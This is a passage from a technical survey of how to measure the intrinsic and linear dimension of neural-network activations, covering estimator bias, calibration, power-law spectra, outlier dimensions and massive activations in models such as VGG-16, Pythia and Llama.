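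Facco and colleagues propose testing whether such a dimension is well defined by running TwoNN on smaller and smaller random subsamples, which moves the neighbours farther apart. If the estimate stays level over some range of sample sizes, they take it as the dimension at those scales. Ansuini and colleagues ran this test on the version of VGG-16 they had adapted to rendered images, reducing the sample from 1,440 images to 90. They found that the estimates were stable over a wide range, but said the values for early and middle layers were probably too low.

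The test is weak in high dimensions, because a biased estimate also changes slowly with sample size. Over the same range of sample sizes, the formula gives 42 to 51 for a flat cloud with 100 equal dimensions, so the estimate changes by only about a fifth and stays at around half the true value. For a cloud with 20 dimensions, the formula gives 15 to 17. A nearly level curve therefore cannot show by itself that an estimate is close to the number of local coordinates.

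Finite-scale estimates work better for comparing networks, such as the image classifiers whose error rates the TwoNN estimate tracked closely. Each comparison must use the same number of inputs, since both the bias and the scale depend on sample size. Changing the neighbours can also reveal different structure, as in Osman and colleagues' experiments with nouns. The estimate doesn't have to equal the number of coordinates for these uses, but it does if the dimension gap is to show how many linear directions a cloud fills for each of its local dimensions.

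### Correcting the estimate by calibration

If the bias is predictable, one can try to correct for it. Calibrated estimators do this by applying the same measurement to artificial data of known dimension.

Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, average −log log(r₂/r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are a point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, or a version that uses more distant neighbours. They prove that, for points on a smooth manifold of dimension d whose density has upper and lower limits, this average approaches log d plus a known constant as the amount of data grows. In small samples, the average rises more slowly than log d as d increases. They therefore simulate 1,000 Gaussian clouds for each dimension, fit a straight line to the results, and use the line to convert a measured average into a dimension.

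The square-root growth described above explains why such a line has a slope below 1. It also implies that the slope should fall towards one half at very high dimensions, so no single line can fit the whole range. Ong and colleagues fitted theirs to dimensions of 1 to 20 for benchmark data and 10 to 40 for most real data. They say that a rough idea of the dimension helps in choosing the range, and that artificial data other than Gaussian clouds may change the calibration.

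Huang and colleagues build on an estimator called DANCo, which uses angles as well as distances. For each point, it finds the ten nearest neighbours, compares their distances, and measures the angles between the directions to them. It then simulates the same number of points spread uniformly through a ball of each candidate dimension, and chooses the dimension whose simulated distances and angles best match the data's. On 24 artificial manifolds, DANCo had an average error of 6.3%, compared with 11.1% for TwoNN and 18.8% for the MLE.

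The angles carry information about dimension because they vary less in higher dimensions, and their average also changes. If neighbours are very close, the directions to them are random and the average angle is 90 degrees. In a sparse high-dimensional cloud, all points are about equally far apart, so any three form a nearly equilateral triangle and the average angle is close to 60 degrees. Huang and colleagues used two versions of the comparison. The "Full" version matches both the average and the spread of the angles, while the "Profiled" version matches only the spread.

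They prefer the Profiled version when activation vectors differ in length, because unequal lengths can make the average angle smaller than in any simulated ball. In a simulation with a known dimension of 70, unequal lengths lowered the Full estimate to 23, while the Profiled estimate was 67.

They applied both versions to four image classifiers, using 500 images at a time from the seven ImageNet categories that Ansuini and colleagues used. They used GRIDE with the fifth and tenth neighbours for the distances. The table shows the layer where the Profiled estimate peaks and the output layer. The TwoNN value for AlexNet comes from the same study and layer, and the other TwoNN values are the peaks that Ansuini and colleagues report for the VGG and ResNet families.

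| Network | TwoNN at peak | Full at peak | Profiled at peak | Full at output | Profiled at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 65 | 17 | 115 | 22 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | 100–120 | 18 | 197 | 18 | 20 |
| ResNet-18 | 100–120 | 37 | 248 | 29 | 33 |
| ResNet-34 | 100–120 | 37 | 245 | 24 | 31 |

The Profiled estimates are about 1.6 to 2.5 times the TwoNN estimates at the peak, but the Full estimates are well below TwoNN. The choice between the two versions therefore changes the result by a factor of 7 to 11. The average angles at the peak are only 46 to 53 degrees. Angles this small support the Profiled version, but they also mean that no simulated ball matches these layers well.

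The saddle-point formula gives another correction. By this formula, TwoNN would return 65 from 500 points if they were drawn from a Gaussian cloud with equal variances in about 170 dimensions, whereas the Profiled estimate for AlexNet is 115. Each corrected value is the dimension of the artificial cloud that most resembles the layer by some measure, and the layer may have fewer local coordinates than that.

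### How much of the gap remains

Calibration matters most in layers where the gap was already small. At the peak in VGG-16, the sample of 500 images limits the gap to about 5 with the TwoNN estimate and 2.5 with the Profiled estimate. In the two ResNets, the Profiled estimate lowers the limit to about 2. Estimation bias could account for half or more of the gap in these layers.

The correction is much smaller in the last hidden layer of VGG-16. By the formula, a TwoNN estimate of 18 from 500 points corresponds to 22 or 23 equal dimensions, which reduces the gap from 11 to about 9. Huang and colleagues found similarly small corrections in the output layers of AlexNet, where calibration raised the estimate from 17 to 22, and VGG-16, where both calibrated estimates were 20 or less.

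The correction is even smaller for Pythia. With 10,000 points, an estimate of 10 corresponds to just over 10 equal dimensions and an estimate of 30 to about 40, differences far too small to explain a hundredfold gap.

The bias in a cloud with equal variances is much too weak to explain Pythia's numbers, a nearest-neighbour estimate in the tens alongside a PC count of about 1,000. The linear dimension is also too low in small samples, as Chun and colleagues showed for the participation ratio, and this partly offsets the bias of TwoNN. For a flat cloud with 1,000 equal dimensions, their approximation and the formula together put the linear dimension at 1.9 times the TwoNN estimate with 500 points and 4.4 times with 10,000. Even if the cloud filled all 4,096 dimensions of a layer, the ratio with 10,000 points would be just under 7, and TwoNN would return more than 400.

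## Variance spectra with long tails

In a flat cloud of points, the gap between the linear and nearest-neighbour estimates can be much larger when the variance is spread unevenly across directions than when it is equal. Many low-variance directions are then needed to reach a high threshold of explained variance in PCA. Together, those directions mostly add a nearly constant amount to the distances between points, so they raise the nearest-neighbour estimate far less than the PC count.

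### Thresholds and power laws

The PC count is well defined when the spectrum drops sharply. If 20 eigenvalues equal 1 and the other 4,076 equal 0.00001, the count is 19 at 90% of the variance and 20 at 99%. When the eigenvalues fall smoothly, there is no natural cutoff, and the count depends largely on the threshold. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) objects to PCA thresholds for this reason, calling the threshold an arbitrary extra parameter.

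A power law shows how strong the effect is. Suppose the n-th eigenvalue is n^(−α), with α above 1, and the layer is very wide. The variance beyond the k-th component is then about k^(1−α)/(α − 1), and the total variance is a constant, ζ(α) = 1 + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + … If the PC count may leave out a share ε of the total, it is roughly

k = [ε·(α − 1)·ζ(α)]^(−1/(α − 1))

Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% reduces ε tenfold, which multiplies the count by 10^(1/(α − 1)). This factor is 10 for α = 2, 100 for α = 1.5 and 100,000 for α = 1.2.

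Counts that large exceed the width of any real layer, so the width soon affects the count too. For α = 1.5, the formula gives about 5,900 components at the 99% threshold. The actual count is about 520 in a layer of 1,024 units, 1,200 in one of 4,096 units and 2,300 in one of 16,384 units. If α is below 1, the count keeps growing as the layer widens, and its share of the width approaches a fixed value. For α = 0.5, that value is 81% at the 90% threshold and 98% at the 99% threshold.

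### Large and small gaps in a flat cloud

The table gives rough linear and nearest-neighbour dimensions for 10,000 points from a Gaussian cloud with 4,096 coordinates and power-law eigenvalues. The nearest-neighbour values come from the saddle-point formula. The linear dimensions use the exact eigenvalues, and a real sample would give slightly lower PC counts.

| α | PC count at 90% | PC count at 99% | Participation ratio | Apparent nearest-neighbour dimension | Gap at 90% | Gap at 99% |
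|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 60 | 2.5 | about 20 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 48 | 1,200 | 5.5 | about 40 | 1.2 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 560 | 3,200 | 16 | about 70 | 8 | about 45 |

All three clouds are flat and fill all 4,096 dimensions, yet the gap ranges from 0.3 to about 45, depending on the exponent and the threshold. A large gap can therefore occur without curvature. If the participation ratio is the linear dimension, the gap is below 1 in every row, so a gap below 1 does not imply an error in either calculation.

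At the 99% threshold, the gap between the PC count and the nearest-neighbour estimate peaks at about 47 when α is near 1.3. Smaller exponents give longer tails but a narrower gap, because the PC count is already close to the width of the layer while the nearest-neighbour estimate keeps rising.

Threshold-free measures also disagree. *Complexity for deep neural networks* proposes e^S as the dimension, where S is the entropy of the variance spectrum. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, say that e^S is typically close to the participation ratio. The two are not close when the spectrum has a long tail. With α = 1.5, e^S is about 21 and the participation ratio is 5.5, because the entropy gives more weight to the tail.

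The cloud with α = 1.5 needs on the order of 1,000 principal components to reach 99% of the variance, but its participation ratio is below its nearest-neighbour estimate. Pythia shows the same pattern, which joint codes and separate flat patches did not reproduce. The cloud's first five or six components hold about 70% of the variance, within the 60–80% that Lee and colleagues found for the components up to the participation ratio.

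Dimension estimates for a flat power-law cloud also change with layer width much as they do for Pythia. With α = 1.2, widening the layer from 1,024 to 4,096 units adds about 770 principal components and 3.5 nearest-neighbour dimensions per 1,000 units. For Pythia, Lee and colleagues measured increases of 812 and 1.7 per 1,000 units on text from the Pile.

Two of their findings do not fit this explanation. They report TwoNN estimates on the order of 10, whereas flat clouds with a PC count of 1,000 or more give TwoNN estimates of 40 or above. Shuffling words lowered their TwoNN estimate and raised their PC count, but changing a single exponent moves both in the same direction.

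To match the PC count of 200 from 500 images in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, a flat cloud with a power-law variance spectrum would need an exponent of about 1.2. By a rough calculation, TwoNN would give a dimension of about 50 for that cloud, whereas Ansuini and colleagues found 18 for the real activations. A long tail could therefore make the PC count about 4 times the TwoNN estimate in this layer, compared with the measured ratio of 11.

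### Small balls and the size of the sample

For a Gaussian cloud in a layer wide enough not to matter, the nearest-neighbour values follow a simple leading-order rule:

apparent dimension ≈ 2·ln N / (α − 1)

For 10,000 points, this gives 18 for α = 2 and 37 for α = 1.5, slightly below the values in the table. For α = 1.2 it gives 92, well above the table's 70, because a layer of 4,096 units cuts off a substantial part of the tail.

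The rule follows from a classical result about small-ball probabilities, which are the chances that a random point falls very close to a given place. If a Gaussian cloud has infinitely many directions with eigenvalues n^(−α), the probability P(r) of landing within a small distance r satisfies

−ln P(r) ≈ C·r^(−2/(α − 1))

for some constant C. In a cloud with d dimensions, P(r) would shrink as rᵈ. Here it shrinks faster than any power of r, so there is no fixed dimension to find. The apparent dimension at distance r is the slope of ln P(r) against ln r, which is

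(2/(α − 1))·C·r^(−2/(α − 1)) = (2/(α − 1))·(−ln P(r))

The nearest of N points lies at about the distance r where P(r) = 1/N, so replacing −ln P(r) with ln N gives the rule.

Every tenfold increase in the sample therefore adds about 4.6/(α − 1) dimensions, until the sample is large enough for the finite width to matter. This makes the subsampling test of Facco and colleagues more useful for long tails than for equal variances. Going from 90 to 1,440 points raises the estimate by about half when α is between 1.5 and 2, compared with a fifth for 100 dimensions of equal variance. Ansuini and colleagues found stable estimates over a wide range of sample sizes in their adapted VGG-16, which is evidence against a Gaussian with a long-tailed variance spectrum being the whole explanation there.

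Hadfield also tries to predict the TwoNN estimate from the spectrum. The method approximates the squared distances in a Gaussian cloud by those in a cloud with equal variances, choosing the number of dimensions so that the mean and variance of the squared distances match. This approximation goes back to the statisticians Patnaik and Pearson, so Hadfield calls the result the Patnaik–Pearson dimension. If s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of the centred data matrix, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components, it is

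Patnaik–Pearson dimension = (s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

The definition of the Patnaik–Pearson dimension does not quite match the argument behind it. Squared distances depend on variances, so matching their mean and variance gives the ordinary participation ratio. The definition uses standard deviations instead, which gives the tail much more weight. For the flat cloud with α = 1.5, the Patnaik–Pearson dimension is about 320, the participation ratio is 5.5 and the nearest-neighbour (TwoNN) estimate is about 40. Neither formula predicts the TwoNN estimate here, because the mean and variance describe typical distances and nearest neighbours are exceptionally close.

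The Patnaik–Pearson dimension is a linear dimension, although it was introduced as an intrinsic one, and it depends heavily on sample size. Hadfield sampled vectors for individual tokens from the input vocabulary of BERT, which is 768 units wide. As the sample grew from 100 to 10,000 tokens, the dimension rose from 11% to 85% of the width. With 512 tokens, the dimension in BERT fell from about 380 at the input to about 120 in the last layer. With 2,000 tokens in a small DeepSeek model, it fell from about 1,200 to 200 in the early layers and rose to about 500 at the end.

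### Long tails on smooth manifolds

A long tail does not show that the cloud is flat, either. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded large populations of neurons in awake mice that were viewing natural images. The variance of the n-th principal component fell roughly as 1/n. They proved that smoothness limits how slowly such a spectrum can fall. If the responses depend smoothly on d input variables, the exponent must be at least

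α = 1 + 2/d

The tuned populations of De and Chaudhuri, in which each eigenvalue belongs to one frequency, show where the bound comes from. With d input variables, the number of frequencies up to a size f grows as fᵈ, so the n-th eigenvalue has a frequency of about n^(1/d). A small change in the input moves the activations along that component by an amount proportional to its frequency times its standard deviation. Adding the squares of these movements over all components gives a sum proportional to

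Σ n^(2/d)·n^(−α)

This sum is finite only if α − 2/d is greater than 1. If the spectrum falls more slowly, finer and finer components dominate the response to a tiny change in the input, so the code cannot be smooth.

The bound is 3 for one variable, 2 for two, 1.5 for four and 1.2 for ten. A smooth ten-dimensional manifold can therefore have a spectrum whose exponent is close to 1.2, like the flat cloud in the last row of the table. PCA cannot distinguish the two, but a nearest-neighbour estimate might, since it would be about 70 for the flat cloud and about 10 for the manifold if the sample were dense enough.

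In general, the smallest d that the bound allows is 2/(α − 1). The apparent dimension of a flat Gaussian cloud is therefore about ln N times the smallest dimension of a smooth manifold with the same exponent, or about 9 times for N = 10,000 points.

The bound also applies only to the far end of the tail, so researchers cannot use it to rule out a low-dimensional manifold from the part of the spectrum they can measure. The curve with 50 frequencies has 100 equal eigenvalues, and a power law fitted to them would have an exponent of 0. The curve is still smooth and one-dimensional, and it satisfies the bound because all its later eigenvalues are zero.

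Stringer and colleagues tested their theory by showing the mice simpler sets of images. The exponents were larger for sets with fewer dimensions, as the bound predicts. The 1/n spectrum also remained after they removed the power law from the images, so it did not simply come from the images. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent near 1 in macaques too, though from only 166 neurons.

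Later work disputes both the measurement and its explanation. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) finds that two exponents fit the mouse responses better than one, with the later components falling faster than 1/n, and concludes that the responses have a substantially lower dimension. Fadanni and colleagues used an estimator that compares distances within local regions, and support the original claim of a high-dimensional manifold. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, argue that a population of neurons can encode its inputs robustly even when the code is not smooth. They explain the observed spectrum as a compromise between energy use and coding efficiency. Their argument does not contradict the bound, but it weakens the case that a need for smoothness sets the exponent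 in the brain.

### Exponents in trained networks

Power laws are also common in artificial networks. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports them in natural images, language model representations and the intermediate features of neural networks. The paper shows that a layer with random weights can inherit its exponent exactly from its inputs. A power law in a trained layer may therefore reflect the data and be weak evidence of what the network has learned.

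*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted power laws to the covariance spectra of transformer activations at different depths, before and after training. The exponent rose with depth and fell during training. In shallower layers, or after training, it was often below a boundary that the paper calls the high-dimensional line. In the paper's mathematical model, this boundary is an exponent of 1, below which the total variance grows without limit as coordinates are added.

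Measurements at several widths also point to exponents below 1. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained Llama-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, and varied the number of hidden units in the feed-forward (MLP) blocks from one to eight times the width of the rest of the model. The entropy-based dimension e^S grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden units (as its 0.87 to 1.07 power), but the participation ratio grew only as its 0.41 to 0.60 power. Jha and Reagen call this "tail-first growth", because extra units mostly add directions with little variance.

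A single power law would produce both trends. If α lies between 0.5 and 1, e^S grows in proportion to the width and the participation ratio grows as the width to the power 2 − 2α. The measured growth of the participation ratio then implies that α is about 0.7 to 0.8. This estimate is rough because the participation ratio varied a good deal between layers and its fits were poor in two of the three models.

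In a layer of 4,096 units, a flat cloud with α = 0.75 would have a PC count of about 2,800 at 90% and 3,950 at 99%. With 10,000 points, its nearest-neighbour estimate would be about 200, so the PC counts would be about 14 and 19 times as large. However, these exponents describe hidden units inside the feed-forward blocks, so they may not apply to the layers that Lee and colleagues measured in Pythia.

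A fitted exponent also depends on which eigenvalues the fit includes. *Spectral Lens* (2026) therefore defines a separate exponent for each range of ranks, and uses higher ranks for larger models on the reasoning that they have learned more directions, so their unresolved tail starts later. This may make models of different sizes more comparable, but only if the tail starts at the assumed rank. Two papers can correctly report different exponents for the same layer if the slope changes along the spectrum.

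### Errors in the linear estimates

Errors in the linear estimate can also change the gap. Sample size limits the PC count, and this matters most for long tails. The flat cloud with α = 1.2 needs about 3,200 components to reach 99% of its variance, but a sample of 500 points can give at most 499. TwoNN would return about 50 from the same sample, so the gap would be at most a factor of 10, compared with about 45 from 10,000 points.

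Noise has the opposite effect. Adding independent noise of equal variance to every unit in the cloud with α = 2, so that noise makes up 5% of the total variance, raises the PC count at 99% from 60 to about 3,300. The count rises this much because the components must capture most of the noise to reach the threshold. The count at 90% rises only from 6 to 11, and the participation ratio only from 2.5 to 2.8. Noise is a greater problem in brain recordings than in trained networks, which normally give the same activations for the same input.

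Parallel analysis, which Fadanni and colleagues include among the standard linear methods, is one way to exclude noise. It repeatedly shuffles each coordinate separately across the data points, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and recomputes the eigenvalues each time. It then keeps only the original components whose eigenvalues exceed nearly all the shuffled ones. However, this also discards real directions with little variance. By a rough calculation, it would keep only 70 to 80 of the 4,096 directions in the flat cloud with α = 1.5, if every unit had about the same variance.

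The participation ratio has a sampling bias that researchers can correct more directly. For centred activations, the ratio is the square of the mean squared vector length, divided by the mean squared inner product between the activation vectors of two independent inputs. The usual calculation averages over all pairs in a sample of N inputs, including each input paired with itself. These self-pairs are 1/N of all pairs, and they inflate the denominator because a vector's inner product with itself is its squared length, which is usually much larger than its inner product with another vector. For vectors of similar length, this adds about 1/N to the reciprocal of the participation ratio.

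Chun and colleagues remove most of the bias by averaging only over terms in which all the inputs are different. Centring the data brings in products of up to four inputs, so the corrected average needs at least four inputs. A small bias remains because the participation ratio is a ratio of two estimates. When not every unit has been recorded, as in most brain experiments, they apply the same correction to the units. They also measure the response to each input twice and multiply values from different trials, so that noise that is independent between trials averages out.

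They tested the correction on Llama 3 by reducing the number of sentences from 483 to 48. The uncorrected participation ratio was far too low in the smaller sample, though it kept the broad rise and fall across layers. The approximation above gives an uncorrected value of about 39 for a true value of 200 with 48 sentences. The corrected estimate changed little with the number of sentences and revealed smaller differences between layers. Correcting for the number of units made almost no difference, as expected, because all 4,096 were available.

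This bias matters less for spectra dominated by a few directions. For the flat cloud with α = 1.2, the true participation ratio is about 16, and a sample of 483 would give about 15. However, correcting the participation ratio does not recover the components missing from the PC count.

Noise also affects the nearest-neighbour estimate. Chun and colleagues simulated noisy responses on a smooth curved manifold and found that TwoNN greatly overestimated its dimension. They recovered the correct value by applying their corrected participation ratio to points within smaller and smaller balls. Noise can therefore widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether it raises the linear dimension or the nearest-neighbour estimate by the larger factor.

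## Outlier dimensions and unequal vector lengths

A joint code and a set of flat patches can each reproduce Pythia's high PC count and low TwoNN estimate, but both spread the variance too evenly to match its low participation ratio. Many language models have a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest, which could concentrate the variance in a few directions. Researchers usually discuss these coordinates under the term *anisotropy*, which covers several properties of a point cloud.

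### What anisotropy can mean

A cloud is anisotropic if it is not spread equally in all directions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual picture for language models, in which the vectors lie in a narrow cone and even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses a different measure of anisotropy, the share of the variance along the first principal component after centring.

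The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose a cloud varies equally in every direction around its mean, and the mean lies three times as far from the origin as a typical point lies from the mean. The average cosine similarity is then about 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Conversely, a cloud centred on the origin can have an average cosine similarity of zero while one outlier dimension holds nearly all its variance.

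Vectors can also differ greatly in length. Bernas and colleagues cite earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter input vectors than rare ones.

A different preprocessing step affects each of these properties. Centring subtracts the mean vector from every vector. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Length normalisation divides each vector by its length.

| Operation | Large shared mean | Outlier dimension with large variance | Unequal vector lengths |
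|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Removes it | No effect | Usually little effect |
| Standardising | Removes it | Removes it | Usually little effect |
| Normalising length | Leaves the cone | Weakens it | Removes them |

Centring moves every point by the same amount, so it leaves distances between points and nearest-neighbour estimates unchanged. The covariance matrix is computed from deviations from the mean, so a large shared mean does not contribute to the dimension gap unless PCA is run on uncentred vectors. In the round cloud above, the direction of the mean would then account for 90% of the total. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) points out that language model activations have large means, and that RankMe, another measure of effective dimension, does not subtract them.

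### One outlier dimension in a flat cloud

The table gives calculated results for a Gaussian cloud with 100 uncorrelated coordinates, one of which holds 95% of the variance while the other 99 share the rest equally. The nearest-neighbour values come from the saddle-point formula for 10,000 points.

| Measure | Raw cloud | After standardising |
|---|---|---|
| PC count at 90% | 1 | 90 |
| PC count at 99% | 81 | 99 |
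| Participation ratio | 1.1 | 100 |
| Apparent nearest-neighbour dimension | about 48 | about 56 |
| Gap at 90% | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| Gap at 99% | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The cloud fills 100 dimensions in both columns. The outlier dimension lowers the PC count, and at the 90% threshold the count falls below the nearest-neighbour estimate. Outlier dimensions therefore cannot by themselves explain a PC count far above that estimate.

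The participation ratio is especially sensitive to a single high-variance direction. If one direction holds a share p of the variance, the ratio cannot exceed 1/p², so a direction with half the variance limits it to at most 4. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) uses a version computed from the energy in each activation dimension, and this version has the same weakness.

TwoNN changes much less because it does not weight directions by their variance. In the raw cloud, the outlier's standard deviation is about 43 times that of any other coordinate, so a point's nearest neighbours almost always have a similar value on it. Among the points with similar outlier values, the other 99 coordinates determine which are closest. Having fewer points to choose from lowers the estimate from 56 to 48. If the outlier's standard deviation were 1,000 times that of the others, TwoNN would still return about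 36.

Bernas and colleagues say that concentration along a few dominant directions effectively reduces the intrinsic dimension. In this example, such concentration greatly reduces the linear dimension and moderately reduces the nearest-neighbour estimate, but the intrinsic dimension remains 100.

An outlier dimension could explain Pythia's low participation ratio, which the earlier explanations could not. Suppose one outlier dimension holds 60% of the variance and the joint code with ten circular variables holds the other 40%. By a rough calculation, the participation ratio drops from 39 to 2.8 and the PC count at 99% from 1,080 to about 730, while TwoNN should stay near 12. Adding the same outlier to the 100 flat patches that cross at one point lowers their participation ratio from 1,000 to 2.8 and leaves the PC count at about 980. Both clouds then have a PC count on the order of 1,000,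 a TwoNN estimate on the order of 10 and a participation ratio below TwoNN, as Lee and colleagues found for Pythia. The low participation ratio is therefore compatible with both explanations and doesn't help to choose between them.

### Massive activations

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) with first identifying extremely large activations in certain dimensions of GPT-2. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described "massive activations" in language models. According to the summary of that work in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), single units exceed typical values by factors of a thousand to a million on delimiters and special tokens, particularly the token that marks the beginning of the text, and these activations act as biases that do not depend on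 the input.

Massive activations occur in a few tokens and make those tokens' vectors far longer than the others, whereas the outlier in the worked example varied across the whole cloud.

Sun and colleagues' criterion requires a coordinate to exceed both 100 in absolute value and 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same vector. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, applied it to 24 recent open models and found that 20 met it. The largest values ranged from 122 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to nearly 700,000 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Three of the four Qwen3.5 models failed because their activations were small overall. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed because its peak of 7,968 was only about 574 times the median of 13.9 in the same vector.

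Vision networks also have massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that they appear in early layers of vision transformers and grow gradually with depth in a ResNet-18. They then persist in the running total to which each block adds its output.

#### How one long vector dominates the spectrum

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single very long vector forces a low linear dimension. Put the vectors of one text into a matrix, one row per token, without centring. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Now project every vector onto the direction of the first. The first vector contributes M, and each of the others contributes its squared length times cos²θ, where θ is its angle to the first. If these contributions add up to αR, then

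share of the top direction ≥ (M + αR)/(M + R)

because the top direction captures at least as much as any other direction. In a text of 1,000 tokens whose first vector is 100 times as long as the rest, M is 10,000 and R is 999 in units of one ordinary squared length. The top direction therefore holds at least 91% of the total even if α is zero. Centring hardly changes this, since one vector in 1,000 moves the mean by only a thousandth of its length.

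In six models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's vector grew longer by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually in the first few layers, and that the entropy of the spectrum dropped at the same depth. They tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first MLP block adds to the first token. That token's vector then stayed no more than twice as long as the others, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In the last layers of an unaltered model, the other vectors grow longer, the lengths become more equal and the entropy rises again.

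#### Which tokens the cloud contains

These long vectors would barely change a nearest-neighbour estimate. If they make up one point in 1,000, the other 999 have almost the same nearest neighbours as they would without them. Including the first token of each text can therefore reduce the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance to 1, while leaving the TwoNN estimate nearly unchanged.

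*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two principal components were enough to explain 50–90% of the variance in Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2 models, in layers with large activations. In Llama-3-8B, it took hundreds at every depth, and the largest activations reached only 30–40. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found enormous first-token vectors in Llama-3-8B. The two results are compatible if the sample in *Model Internal Sleuthing* left out the first token.

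*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) collected 10 million vectors for each type of activation in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and excluded those whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. The effective rank of the running total was then around 90% of the layer's width, or roughly 3,700 dimensions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.02 in the closely related Llama 3 8B, which corresponds to an effective dimension close to 1. The comparison is loose because they analysed each text separately and did not centre the vectors, but a few long vectors can evidently change a linear dimension by a factor of thousands.

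Length normalisation can help distinguish a few long vectors from an outlier dimension that varies in every vector. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* describes a layer of 1,024 units in which one direction held 99.5% of the variance and the effective rank was 1.06. Dividing each token's vector by the root mean square of its coordinates raised the effective rank to 309. If the dominant direction had been a Gaussian outlier present in every vector, it would still have held about 92% of the variance after this step, and the effective rank could not have exceeded about 2.4. The direction's dominance must therefore have come mostly from a minority of very long vectors.

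Outliers are not always this strong. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 2,048 token vectors from 100 prompts and centred them. The largest dimension held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and the top five held about 19%. A dimension with 9% of the variance still allows a participation ratio of up to 123, so correcting for outliers matters much less in these samples.

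### Anisotropy and TwoNN during training

Razzhigaev and colleagues measured anisotropy and estimated dimension with TwoNN in transformers, using batches of at least 4,096 vectors from Wikipedia text. In decoders, which predict the next token from the preceding ones, the first principal component's share of the variance was highest in the middle layers. In encoders, which read the whole text at once, it was more even across layers. The decoder pattern fits the finding by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues of low entropy at that depth.

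During training, anisotropy in the decoders grew and then levelled off, while the TwoNN estimate, averaged across layers, rose sharply and later declined. Two other local estimators gave similar results. If a growing dominant direction controlled the TwoNN estimate, the estimate should have fallen from the start. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report PC counts for these models, so their results do not show how the gap between the PC count and the TwoNN estimate changed.

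Massive activations appeared at around step 1,000 in the two Pythia models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues followed, close to when Lee and colleagues saw the TwoNN estimate fall. The two changes may be related, but Lee and colleagues used only the last token of each sequence, so long first-token vectors could not have lowered their estimate directly.

### When a dominant direction also lowers TwoNN

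A dominant direction can pull TwoNN down a long way if it is extreme enough. The brightness change that cut Ansuini and colleagues' estimate for handwritten digits from about 13 to about 3 was very large:

new pixel value = old pixel value + 100·ξ

where ξ is a random number between 0 and 1, the same for every pixel of an image. The network still classified about 98% of the altered images correctly.

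Each image has 784 pixels, so the change moves an image by up to 100·√784 = 2,800 units along one direction. If the original pixel values run from 0 to 1, two digits are typically only about 10 units apart. In a sample of 2,000 images, only about 14 others would be within 10 units of a given image in brightness. The neighbours TwoNN uses come from this small group, and their distances increasingly reflect brightness alone, so the cloud looks almost like a line.

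The linear dimension falls even further. By the same rough calculation, brightness accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance, so the PC count is 1 at both the 90% and 99% variance thresholds. With TwoNN at 3, the gap would be about 0.3. The perturbation therefore lowers TwoNN without producing a large gap.

Standardising does not help here. The brightness direction involves all pixels equally, so every pixel has nearly the same variance, and dividing each by its standard deviation changes little more than the overall scale. A participation ratio computed from the energy in each pixel would also be misleading, because it would be nearly 784 for a cloud that is almost a line. Subtracting each image's own average brightness would remove the perturbation.

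### When vectors differ in length

In the simulation where unequal lengths lowered the Full estimate, Huang and colleagues drew Gaussian vectors in 70 dimensions, multiplied each by its own random factor S, and placed them in a 100-dimensional space. The multiplication leaves the intrinsic dimension at 70. The logarithm of S had standard deviation σ, and at σ = 0.25 about two-thirds of the factors lie between 0.78 and 1.28 times the median.

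The table compares the Full estimate with a calibrated estimate that uses distances alone.

| Spread of lengths (σ) | Average angle | Distances only | Distances and angles (Full) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65° | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 0.15 | 56° | 64.6 | 35.9 |
| 0.25 | 48° | 71.2 | 22.8 |
| 0.35 | 41° | 84.5 | 18.1 |

At σ = 0.25, dividing each vector by its known factor restored the Full estimate from 22.8 to 71.9. Unequal lengths do not lower nearest-neighbour estimates in general. The angles caused this drop, since the estimate from distances alone was 71.2 at the same σ and rose as the lengths became more unequal.

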